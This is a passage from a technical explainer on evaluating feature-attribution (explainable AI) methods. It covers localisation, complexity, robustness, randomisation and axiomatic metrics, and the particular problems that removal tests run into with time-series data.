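| 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | hit | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 6, 2, 0 | miss | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1 | hit | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Raising one background pixel's attribution from 4 to 6 turns a hit into a miss but doesn't change the rank accuracy. Putting all of the dog's attribution on one of its pixels halves the rank accuracy without changing the mass accuracy.

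The mass formula works only without negative values. With −4, −2 and 0 on the background, the first row would score 9/3 = 3 on a scale that should end at 1. Arras and colleagues therefore merged the three colour values of each pixel into one non-negative number, since they cared about location and not colour. They tried ten ways of merging and reported the best one for each explainer and metric. For the Titanic passenger, the same step could erase the difference between evidence for and against survival.

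Two metrics in this family, Attribution Localisation and Relevance Mass Accuracy, gave the same score for every photograph in the Quantus tutorial, so reporting both adds no evidence. Relevance Rank Accuracy gave 0.00004 for all 20 photographs, while Relevance Mass Accuracy ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. The constant score looks like the result of a fault in the version the developers ran.

A mask for a photograph of a dog is easy to make because an annotator can see where the dog is without special training or knowledge of the network, and one outline labels thousands of pixels. Object-detection researchers had already annotated many photographs, so Zhang and colleagues used existing boxes for 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC and existing outlines for 40,137 images from COCO, two standard collections of photographs. Arras and colleagues needed no annotators because they worked with computer-drawn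 scenes of coloured shapes. They rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for each object, which gave them masks for 10,000 images.

Few people could outline an arrhythmia in a heartbeat recording, which is one reason many time-series benchmarks insert the evidence artificially. A table has nothing to outline, and a mask over its columns would only reflect someone's theory about which columns ought to matter.

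Even for photographs, an outline marks the object and not the evidence the network used. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". An attribution that correctly highlighted the hillside would score poorly. Their own scenes avoid this with a plain grey background, and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines which object matters. For harder questions, which involve counting or comparing objects, they still had to define several alternative masks because there was no single way to decide which objects were relevant.

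The size and position of the object also affect the score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC with one of the networks, slightly below the centre baseline, which doesn't use the network. Relevance Mass Accuracy has a similar problem, because an even attribution scores 0.6 if the dog fills 60% of the picture.

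Zhang and colleagues also widened every mask by 15 pixels, because one explainer's maps were only seven pixels across before enlargement. That margin is small in an image at least 224 pixels wide, but in a recording of 50 time steps, an extra 15 steps on each side could cover more than half of the series.

Focus needs no drawn masks. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) introduced the metric, and Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, describe how it works. It arranges four pictures in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. For example, a mosaic might contain two tabby cats and two sports cars. The score is

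Focus = tp / (tp + fp)

where tp is the sum of the positive attributions on the target pictures and fp is the sum on the others. If the cats get 6 and the cars get 2, Focus is 0.75. An even spread gives 0.5.

Focus uses each picture's label as the mask, and every quarter of the mosaic is an ordinary photograph of the kind the network was trained on. Focus also counts background, such as the carpet behind a cat, as legitimate evidence. It assumes that evidence for a class appears only, or mainly, in pictures of that class. When this assumption fails, a low score can be informative. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* compares mosaics with high and low scores, such as 0.85 and 0.60, to find visual features that mislead the network.

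A mosaic is twice as wide and twice as high as a single picture. Many image networks can process it anyway because they apply the same filters everywhere and then average the results. A network for passenger records has one input for each column, so it can't take four passengers' records joined into one.

### Complexity

Complexity metrics reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, because a person can't do much with an explanation that marks everything.

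The metric that Quantus calls Complexity is the entropy of the attribution shares:

pᵢ = abs(aᵢ) / Σ abs(aⱼ)

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A lower value is better. For the attribution 3, 2, 1, 0 from the earlier four-input model, the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and H is 1.01. If an explainer wrongly reports 10 instead of 3 for the first input, H falls to 0.69. The error improves the score, so a good complexity score is not evidence that the attribution is correct.

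Entropy reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d inputs have equal shares. This maximum is 10.82 for a map of 224 by 224 pixels and 2.48 for a table with 12 columns.

| Attribution | Entropy | Ceiling | Entropy / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 50 of 50,176 pixels | 3.91 | 10.82 | 0.36 |
| Spread evenly over all 12 columns | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Gradient maps in the Quantus tutorial | 10.34 to 10.57 | 10.82 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

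The second attribution has lower raw entropy and therefore appears simpler, even though it is spread as evenly as possible and the first uses only a thousandth of the image. Raw scores therefore can't be compared across data types. They should at least be divided by ln d first.

Raw entropy also depends on resolution. Suppose a sensor records 500 values per second instead of 250, and each attribution splits evenly between two new time steps. The plotted explanation looks the same, but its entropy rises by ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling the height and width of a picture adds ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy also treats every input as a separate item, so 50 adjacent pixels on a dog's face get the same score as 50 scattered ones, although the first map is much easier to read because people see connected regions.

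Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the absolute attributions sorted from lowest to highest, so that a₍₁₎ is the smallest, the formula is

G = Σ (2i − d − 1) a₍ᵢ₎ / (d Σ a₍ᵢ₎)

A higher value is better. G is 0 when the attribution is spread evenly, 0.42 for attributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and (d − 1)/d when one of the d inputs gets everything. The maximum is therefore 0.92 for 12 columns and almost exactly 1 for the image. This makes Sparseness easier to compare across data types than raw entropy. The gradient maps in the Quantus tutorial scored between 0.39 and 0.50.

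Effective Complexity counts the attributions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. The tutorial sets the threshold at 0.00001 and gets a count of 50,176 for 19 photographs and 50,175 for the other one. Almost every pixel in a gradient map exceeds a threshold this low, so the count is uninformative. A higher threshold could make the metric useful for tabular data. The Titanic passenger's attributions of 0.40, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.30 give a count of 4 at the tutorial's threshold and 2 at a threshold of 0.2.

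### Robustness

Robustness metrics measure how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. In the formulas below, a(x) is the attribution for input x, and x′ is a slightly altered copy of x.

| Metric | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Max-Sensitivity | Largest ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ over the altered copies |
| Avg-Sensitivity | Mean of the same distance |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Largest ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ |
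| Relative Input Stability | Largest relative change in attribution per relative change in input |
| Relative Representation Stability | The same, per relative change in one of the network's internal layers |
| Relative Output Stability | The same, per change in the network's output |

Lower scores are better for all six metrics. Suppose a model computes f = x₁x₂ and the explainer uses gradients, so the attribution is (x₂, x₁). At the input (1, 2), the attribution is (2, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes it to (2, 1.1). The input and the attribution have both moved by 0.1, so the Lipschitz ratio for this one altered copy is 0.1/0.1 = 1.

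If x₁ is a duration in years and someone converts it to months, adjusting the model to match, the same change to the input measures 1.2 instead of 0.1. The attribution for x₂ still moves by 0.1, so the Lipschitz ratio drops to 0.08 even though the model makes the same predictions. This problem rarely comes up with images because pixels all share one unit. In a table with ages, fares and sibling counts, the column with the largest numbers can dominate the distance.

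Relative Input Stability avoids the problem because it uses percentage changes. In this example, both the attribution and the input change by 10%, whatever the unit. But a percentage change from zero is undefined, so the code substitutes a small constant. This happens often in tables with many 0/1 columns.

The three relative metrics also have very different scales. In the Quantus tutorial, the same kind of gradient map on 17 photographs scored from 0.34 to 1.81 on Relative Input Stability, from 0.003 to 0.29 on Relative Representation Stability and from 36 to 60 on Relative Output Stability. A user can therefore compare two explainers only by their scores on the same metric.

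All of these metrics assume that a small numerical change to the input is meaningless. This is usually true for a photograph, where slight noise on every pixel is invisible and people would expect the explanation to stay the same. In a passenger record, changing sex from 0 to 1 is numerically no larger than adding one year to the age, but it describes a different person. Even a small change in a continuous column can matter. If a loan model has learned a rule that applies from the age of 18, a good attribution should look different for applicants aged 17.9 and 18.1, but a robustness metric would penalise that difference.

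Distance can be misleading in time series as well. Changing each of 1,000 time steps by 0.01 moves the signal by a Euclidean distance of 0.32, the same as a single spike of 0.32. But the small changes could be ordinary sensor noise, while the spike could be the event the network is supposed to detect.

In the Quantus paper, Hedström and colleagues describe robustness only for cases where the model's output stays about the same. This excludes the worst cases, where the prediction changes and the explanation should change too. But the loan model could give both applicants the same probability for different reasons, and the condition would not exclude that case.

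Continuity shifts the image sideways in small steps and records the network's output and the sum of the attributions in several patches at each step. A good explainer should show smooth changes, because moving a dog a few pixels to the right doesn't change what the image shows. A shift may also be harmless in a heartbeat recording that starts at an arbitrary moment, but in a record of electricity use from midnight to midnight, it moves the evening peak to another hour. In a table of passengers, shifting a row by one column can put a passenger's age in the fare column.

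Unlike the rest of the family, Consistency simplifies each attribution, for example by keeping only the signs of some values, and checks whether inputs with the same simplified attribution get the same predicted class. Like Sufficiency, it depends on which other inputs are in the batch. All 17 photographs in the tutorial scored 0, which may be due more to the small, varied batch than to the explainer.

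### Randomisation and the dispute over MPRT

An attribution should depend on what the network has learned. But Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network, looked strikingly similar to the maps of some popular explainers.

The Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) generates an explanation map for the trained network, replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and generates another map. It continues layer by layer until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original. If the maps stay similar, the explainer isn't using much of what the network learned.

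Taking absolute values of the attributions can change the result. Suppose a linear model has four weights of 1, the input is (8, 4, 2, 0), and the explainer multiplies each input by its weight. The attribution is (8, 4, 2, 0). If the weights are then randomised to −1, 1, −1 and 1, the new attribution is (−8, 4, −2, 0). The rank correlation between the two is −0.4, which counts as a clear change. With absolute values, the two attributions are identical and the correlation is 1.

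Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With absolute values it stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps. Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which derives a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop and a variant of GradCAM that builds on it failed because their maps hardly changed.

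The same paper proposed a second test, which Quantus doesn't include. This test retrains the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then checks whether its attributions differ from those of the network trained on the true labels.

Researchers soon used MPRT to rank explainers and reject some of them. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to this use in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks to run both MPRT and a removal test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of a picture with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods in the removal test, but Guided Backprop did much worse in MPRT.

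They trace part of this contradiction to noise. MPRT often compares maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image processing that compares small patches of two pictures. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. MPRT treats low similarity as good, so an explainer that returns random numbers gets a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are quite noisy, which gives them an advantage.

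They also point out that MPRT scrambles the network from the top down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of still water, the random layers above them can't either, and a correct attribution must give the water a low value both before and after the scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. For a single neuron with random weights, Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive result.

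Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that hardly changed was correct.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the model's weights, but they would use MPRT only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the explainers that pass. Five of the six authors had helped to invent LRP, one of the explainers that MPRT ranks poorly. Their removal test also faces the same objections as other removal tests. But their argument about noise doesn't depend on that test, and it is enough to show that the most dissimilar map shouldn't be taken as the best.

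Failing the test is also hard to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on this task, as plain gradients did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure doesn't prove that an explainer generally ignores the network's weights, because the result applies to a particular combination of explainer, network and task.

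*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) responded with two new versions of MPRT, both now in Quantus. Smooth MPRT addresses the noise by averaging attributions over 50 copies of the input, each with small random changes, before comparing the original network with the scrambled one. Using more than 50 copies changed the results little. Gradient methods lost the most from this averaging, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The overall comparison changed only slightly, though, with the largest gap in SSIM between explainers shrinking from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

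Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the entropy ξ of the attribution rises:

score = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

Here ξ is computed from a histogram of the attribution values, whereas the Complexity metric uses each feature's share of the total attribution. If six of eight attribution values fall into one bin and two into another, the entropy is 0.56. If scrambling the network spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 1.47. A higher score is better because a random network should produce a less orderly explanation. The test computes only two explanations per input, and the order of the layers no longer matters.

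The new score changed the rankings considerably, and Guided Backprop now ranked above the gradient methods. Random attributions, which should rank last, ranked lower than under the original test but still beat some real explainers in a few settings. Hedström and colleagues also rated the three tests from 0 to 1 on how sensibly they reacted to small and large disturbances. In 16 combinations of data, network and explainers, Efficient MPRT was best nine times, Smooth MPRT seven times and the original never. Their average ratings were 0.65, 0.62 and 0.61, so the changes helped only slightly.

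The original test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles an image network layer by layer and reports absolute rank and Pearson correlations.

None of the three versions transfers easily to small inputs. SSIM compares patches of a picture, so a table needs another measure, usually rank correlation. For two unrelated rankings of d items, the rank correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1). That is 0.004 for 50,176 pixels but 0.30 for 12 columns, so a correlation of 0.3 is strong evidence of similarity in an image but could easily be chance in a table. Averaging over many rows only partly reduces this noise, because all rows share the same scrambled network. Repeating the scrambling with different random weights would work better.

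Efficient MPRT has another problem with short attributions. If 12 values each fall into a separate bin both before and after scrambling, the entropy is ln 12 both times and the score is 0, however the attributions changed. Hedström and colleagues say that users may have to adapt the number of bins to the size of the explanation. Smooth MPRT adds noise to the input, which again raises the question of what a small change means in a 0/1 column.

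Random Logit, the fourth metric in this family, keeps the network intact and compares the explanation for the original class with one for a randomly chosen other class. The two maps should differ. In the Quantus tutorial, their similarity ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. High similarity doesn't always mean the explanation method is flawed. Arras and colleagues point out that an image classifier processes a picture in much the same way for every class until its last layer, so similar maps are to be expected.

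The test also works best with many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. With only two, the probability of one class is 1 minus the probability of the other, so their gradient attributions differ only in sign, and taking absolute values makes them identical. A two-class model, such as one that predicts survival on the Titanic, would therefore fail the test purely because of this arithmetic.

### Axiomatic metrics

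Axiomatic metrics check whether an attribution follows a rule that the metrics' designers consider mandatory. They depend less on images than the other families do, but they still need a blank input or a threshold.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output for the real input x and the output for a blank input x⁰:

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁰)

In the four-input model f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d, with all inputs at 1 and a blank input of zeros, the two outputs differ by 6. The correct attribution 3, 2, 1, 0 passes, but so does 0, 0, 0, 6, which gives all the credit to d, an input with no effect. If the blank input is 0.5 everywhere, the difference is 3 and the attribution 3, 2, 1, 0 fails. A pass or a fail therefore means little unless the metric and the explainer use the same blank input.

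The Quantus tutorial tests Integrated Gradients attributions with the Completeness metric. Integrated Gradients satisfies Completeness by design, apart from small numerical errors, yet all 20 photographs failed. The result reflects the settings more than the explainer. Scaling the attributions before the test would break the sum, and so would using different blank inputs for the explainer and the metric. Rounding could also cause a strict equality test to fail.

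Non-Sensitivity counts the features that have zero attribution but affect the output when changed, plus those that have nonzero attribution but no effect on the output when changed. For the four-input model, the attributions 3, 2, 1, 0 give a count of zero, and 3, 2, 0, 1 give a count of two.

That result again depends on a suitable replacement value. Overwriting with "black" would change nothing, as in the removal test on this model, so all four features would look irrelevant and the correct attribution would get three errors. In the tutorial, the metric overwrote pixels in groups of 6,272, only eight per picture, and it returned 2 for every photograph.

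Input Invariance adds a constant to every input value and adjusts the network's first layer so that the output stays the same. The attribution should also stay the same. For example, if f = 2x and x = 3, subtracting 1 from the input gives 2, and the adjusted model f′ = 2x + 2 still returns 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, so it passes, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives 6 before the shift and 4 after it, so that explainer fails. The gradient maps in the tutorial passed for 19 of 20 photographs.

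This rule assumes that the zero point of the data is arbitrary. That is reasonable for pixel values, which some programs store from 0 to 255 and others from −1 to 1, and for temperatures in Celsius. But zero siblings aboard means no siblings, so an explainer that measures contributions from that zero can reasonably give a different result when the zero is moved.

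## Why removing values works differently in a time series

A removal test measures lost information only if the replacement value carries no information itself. A grey patch in a photograph comes reasonably close to meeting this condition. In a time series, almost any replacement number is also a plausible reading, so it may influence the network's output as a real reading would.

### Values, neighbours and jumps

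Zero means different things in different recordings. In a rain gauge it is the usual reading on a dry day, in an electrocardiogram it is close to the resting level between beats, and in a pressure log it may mean the sensor lost its connection. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, warned that a zero could indicate an anomaly. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds that setting time points to zero often biases the data in a way that can help the classifier. Overwriting an important value could then make the network more confident instead of less.

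Replacing removed values with the signal's average can also produce unrealistic data. A signal that alternates between −1 and 1 has an average of zero but crosses zero only for an instant, so a long stretch at zero is unlike anything in the original recording.

Neighbouring values in a smooth signal are nearly equal, which causes a different problem. Suppose a model returns the largest value in a series shaped like a smooth bump.

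| Values overwritten with 0 | Resulting series | Output | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 2.9, 3, 2.9, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The peak | 1, 2, 2.9, 0, 2.9, 2, 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| The middle five | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All seven | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overwriting the peak lowers the output by only 0.1, and overwriting any other single value changes nothing. Overwriting all seven together lowers it by 3. A test that changes one value at a time, as Faithfulness Estimate does by default, would therefore show almost no effect in this series.

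Overwriting the peak also creates a jump of 2.9, nearly three times the largest step in the original. Many networks for time series contain filters that respond to differences between neighbouring values. Such a filter would respond most strongly where the test was supposed to remove information.

### Scores that depend on the class

Suppose a model classifies a series of five values as "spike" or "flat" using only the largest value. It divides that value by 5 to get the probability of "spike", and the probability of "flat" is 1 minus the result. It correctly classifies 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 as "spike" and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 as "flat", each with probability 1. The table shows what Pixel-Flipping records for the correct class when the attribution is correct.

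| Series | Replacement value | Probability of the correct class after each step | Mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Spike | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When removed values are replaced with zero, the explanation of "spike" gets the best possible score and the explanation of "flat" gets the worst. Replacing them with 5 instead reverses the scores, although the model and the attributions stay the same.

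The evidence for "flat" is that no spike occurs anywhere, so all five values matter equally and every order of removal gives the same score. Replacing values with the series' own minimum, maximum or mean changes nothing, because all three are zero in a flat series. Quantus's "black", "white" and "mean" replacements would therefore leave this input unchanged if they follow the usual conventions.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this problem in four real datasets (FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices) from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks and computed attributions with five explainers for 300 test series per class. They overwrote up to half of each series, in steps of 2%, with zeros, random values, local averages and several other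 replacements.

Their degradation score (DS) works like the symmetric relevance gain for images: it is the mean probability when the least relevant points go first, minus the mean when the most relevant go first. A score of 0 means that the order of removal made no difference. To penalise unequal treatment of the classes, Baer and colleagues subtracted half the difference between the class averages:

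adjusted DS = mean DS − ½ × abs(DS of class 1 − DS of class 0)

In the spike example with zero replacement, the DS is 0.8 for "spike" and 0 for "flat". The mean is 0.4, but the adjusted score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. When two classes have equal numbers of test series, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class scores.

The table gives the results for InceptionTime with zero replacement. The explainer is feature occlusion, which measures how the output changes when it covers parts of the input.

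| Dataset | Classes | Mean DS | Adjusted DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 2 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 2 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 2 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, the scores imply a DS of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. The mean of 0.205 alone would suggest that the explainer works moderately well on the whole dataset. ElectricDevices looks less affected, but it has seven classes, so the penalty averages 21 pairwise differences and a problem with one class can be hard to see in the result.

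The choice of replacement could also reverse the ranking of explainers. For InceptionTime on Wafer, feature occlusion scored 0.278 with zeros, the best of the five explainers, and −0.204 with Gaussian noise, the worst. Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, scored 0.050 with zeros and 0.177 with noise.

Baer and colleagues also tried nine constants between −2 and 2. A value of 0.5 often worked best on FordA and FordB after the class adjustment, but the best constant varied with the dataset, network and explainer. They suspect that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes, in which case no constant would suit every network.

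This might explain an older result. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) concluded that removal tests can evaluate attributions effectively. But according to Baer and colleagues, its experiments changed the predicted label of at most about 60% of the samples in most datasets, with any of the 16 replacement methods.

The results on real data don't show whether the test treats the classes unequally or the explainers really work better for one class. To find out, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated data in which they knew where the evidence was. Each series had 150 time steps of random noise plus one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as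 strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it was twice as long (60 time steps instead of 30).

They scored the attributions of three explainers in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros or noise as the replacement. The other compared the attributions with a reference mask over the pattern, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is high when the largest attributions fall inside the mask. A longer pattern is easier to hit by chance, so they corrected for the share of the series that it covers:

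corrected score = (AUC-PR − share) / (1 − share)

For example, an AUC-PR of 0.7 becomes 0.5 if the pattern covers 40% of the series and 0.625 if it covers 20%.

The mask comparison favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal test favoured class 0 in six. The table details one case, a ResNet with feature occlusion and zero replacement.

| Sine wave | Agreement with the mask | Degradation score |
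|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (weaker) | 0.308 | 0.561 |
| Class 1 (stronger) | 0.681 | 0.231 |

Across datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The attributions therefore differed in quality between the classes, at least by the mask's standard, but the removal test usually ranked the wrong class as better explained. The spike example suggests the opposite direction, since there the class with the stronger signal gets the better removal score, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict without running the network.

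The mask is also an imperfect reference. It covers the whole pattern, but a network can recognise a raised level from its two edges alone, and a correct attribution would then leave most of the window empty. Baer and colleagues suggest that this is why both scores were low for raised levels.

Averages can hide differences between individual series as well as between classes. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore proposes plotting the whole distribution of output drops for each explainer. Quantus users can plot the scores a metric returns, or group them by class, before averaging.

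### Evidence that cancels out

Time series often contain evidence for and against a prediction, and removing both kinds at once can hide their effects. If f = 3a − 3b and both inputs are 1, the output is 0. Setting both inputs to 0 at once leaves it at 0. Setting a to 0 first lowers the output by 3, and then setting b to 0 raises it by 3.

This can make a test give the wrong attribution a better score than the right one. Suppose f = 3a − 3b + c + d and all inputs are 1, so the output is 2.

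| Two highest-ranked inputs | Change when removed together | Sum of changes when removed in turn |
|---|---|---|
| a and b (correct) | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| c and d (wrong) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this flaw has misled research on explainers for time series. Several recent methods ignore the direction of an effect, and tests that remove many points at once reward attributions whose top points all push the same way. They propose the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which adds up the changes between consecutive steps:

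CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here xₖ is the series without the k points that have the largest absolute attributions, and F gives the probabilities of all classes. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. If a two-class model's probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the step counts as 0.4. A higher CPD is better. A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the points with the smallest absolute attributions first, so lower is better.

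The TIMING paper, which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients by that name, compared the measures on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, with a network that predicts whether a patient will die. The explainer Extrmask learns which parts of a series to hide.

| Explainer | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% together (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
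|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed order | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute order | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

When points are removed together, Integrated Gradients scores above or below Extrmask depending only on whether the removal order takes the signs of the attributions into account. Under Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD), which removes points one after another, Integrated Gradients scores higher in both cases. TIMING, which differs from Integrated Gradients by keeping random segments of the original series in place while computing the gradients, scores poorly when points are removed together but best under CPD.

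CPD has its own weakness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Removing positive and negative points alternately can inflate the score. Suppose a network adds two inputs worth +3 each and two worth −3 each, then converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. All four attributions have the same absolute value, so the inputs can be removed in any order. Removing the positive inputs first and then the negative ones moves the probability by a total of 1.00, because it is already near zero when the second positive input is removed. Alternating between the signs keeps returning the probability to 0.5, where it is most sensitive, so the total rises to 1.81 even though the attributions are the same.

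CPD still needs a replacement value. On MIMIC-III, with 10% of the points removed, Integrated Gradients scored 0.243 with the average as the replacement and 0.549 with zero. Gradient SHAP scored 0.250 and 0.522, so the ranking of the two explainers reversed, although the gaps between them are within the margin of error. On the Wafer and Freezer datasets, the two replacements gave identical scores for every explainer, presumably because the average of those standardised series is zero.

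A high CPD also does not guarantee agreement with a reference mask. On Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset with known evidence, TIMING had the highest CPD, 0.208, against 0.158 for the masking method ContraLSP. But ContraLSP scored higher on a measure of how much of the true evidence the attributions recovered, with 0.851 against 0.434 for TIMING.

Faithfulness Correlation, another Quantus metric, avoids the cancellation problem because it compares the output change with the sum of the signed attributions. For a and b above, the change and the sum are both 0, as they should be. If the user turns on absolute values, the attributions add up to 6 while the output still doesn't change, so the correct explanation looks wrong. Quantus has no metric called CPD, but users could approximate it for one class by running Pixel-Flipping on absolute attributions and adding up the steps in the curve it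 returns.

### Changing windows instead of points

Schlegel and colleagues proposed an early fix for the problem of redundant neighbours. They started a short window at each time point whose attribution was in the top 10%, then either reversed the values in that window or replaced them all with their average. Reversal changes only the order of the values, so it tests whether the network relies on the shape of the signal.

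They tried both changes on ten datasets, including FordA and a set of heartbeat recordings, with five explainers and three kinds of network. As a control, they made the same changes at random positions. The table shows how much more accuracy the networks lost when SHAP chose the positions than when the positions were random. "Inverse" replaces each value with the maximum minus that value.

| Network | Zero | Inverse | Reversed window | Averaged window |
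|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Recurrent network | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-based networks | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The windows separated SHAP from chance more clearly in all three networks. Inverting the points SHAP selected reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.46, but inverting random points reduced it by 0.45, so SHAP would have looked excellent without the random control. For DeepLIFT, another explainer, however, replacing values with zeros separated the convolutional network's results from chance slightly better than either kind of window did.

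Replacing values in windows does not solve the class problem. Averaging 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 over all five points gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which flattens the spike, while averaging a flat series changes nothing. Reversing the whole spike series also changes nothing, because it is symmetrical. In Baer and colleagues' experiments on real data, the local average was among the replacements with the strongest class effects. For feature occlusion on FordA with InceptionTime, the class adjustment lowered the mean score from 0.198 to 0.000.

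### Training the network on damaged series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, changed the network's training instead. They replaced random blocks of each training series with Gaussian noise, then used the same kind of noise in the removal test, so the network had already been trained on such noise before the test began. The blocks were one to seven time steps long and together covered 0 to 80% of the series.

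Unlike ROAR, this method doesn't train a new network after removal, so it tests the same network the explainer was applied to. It should also weaken the class effect, because series of every class contain noise during training, which makes noise alone poor evidence for any class. The networks in the two class-effect studies weren't trained this way, so those results can't confirm this.

Turbé and colleagues tested six explainers on three datasets (synthetic signals, FordA and electrocardiograms) with three kinds of network. Their main score is the area under the curve of the drop in the network's output as they remove the most relevant points, so higher is better. These are some of the results for a transformer network.

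| Explainer | Synthetic | FordA | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.943 | 0.650 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.929 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| KernelShap | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates each point's contribution by adding points in many random orders, ranked first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network, but it was also the slowest method. KernelShap, a faster approximation based on the same idea, did about as well as chance.

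The researchers also found that the sizes of the attributions did not match the sizes of the effects. A point with an attribution of 0.1 mattered more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. This is a reason for caution with metrics such as Infidelity, which rely on the exact sizes.

Turbé and colleagues' conclusion that the drop in output can't come from a change in distribution is slightly too strong, because the training noise falls at random positions while an explainer marks positions that belong together. If an attribution marks an entire heartbeat, removing those values leaves a kind of gap that random short blocks rarely produce.

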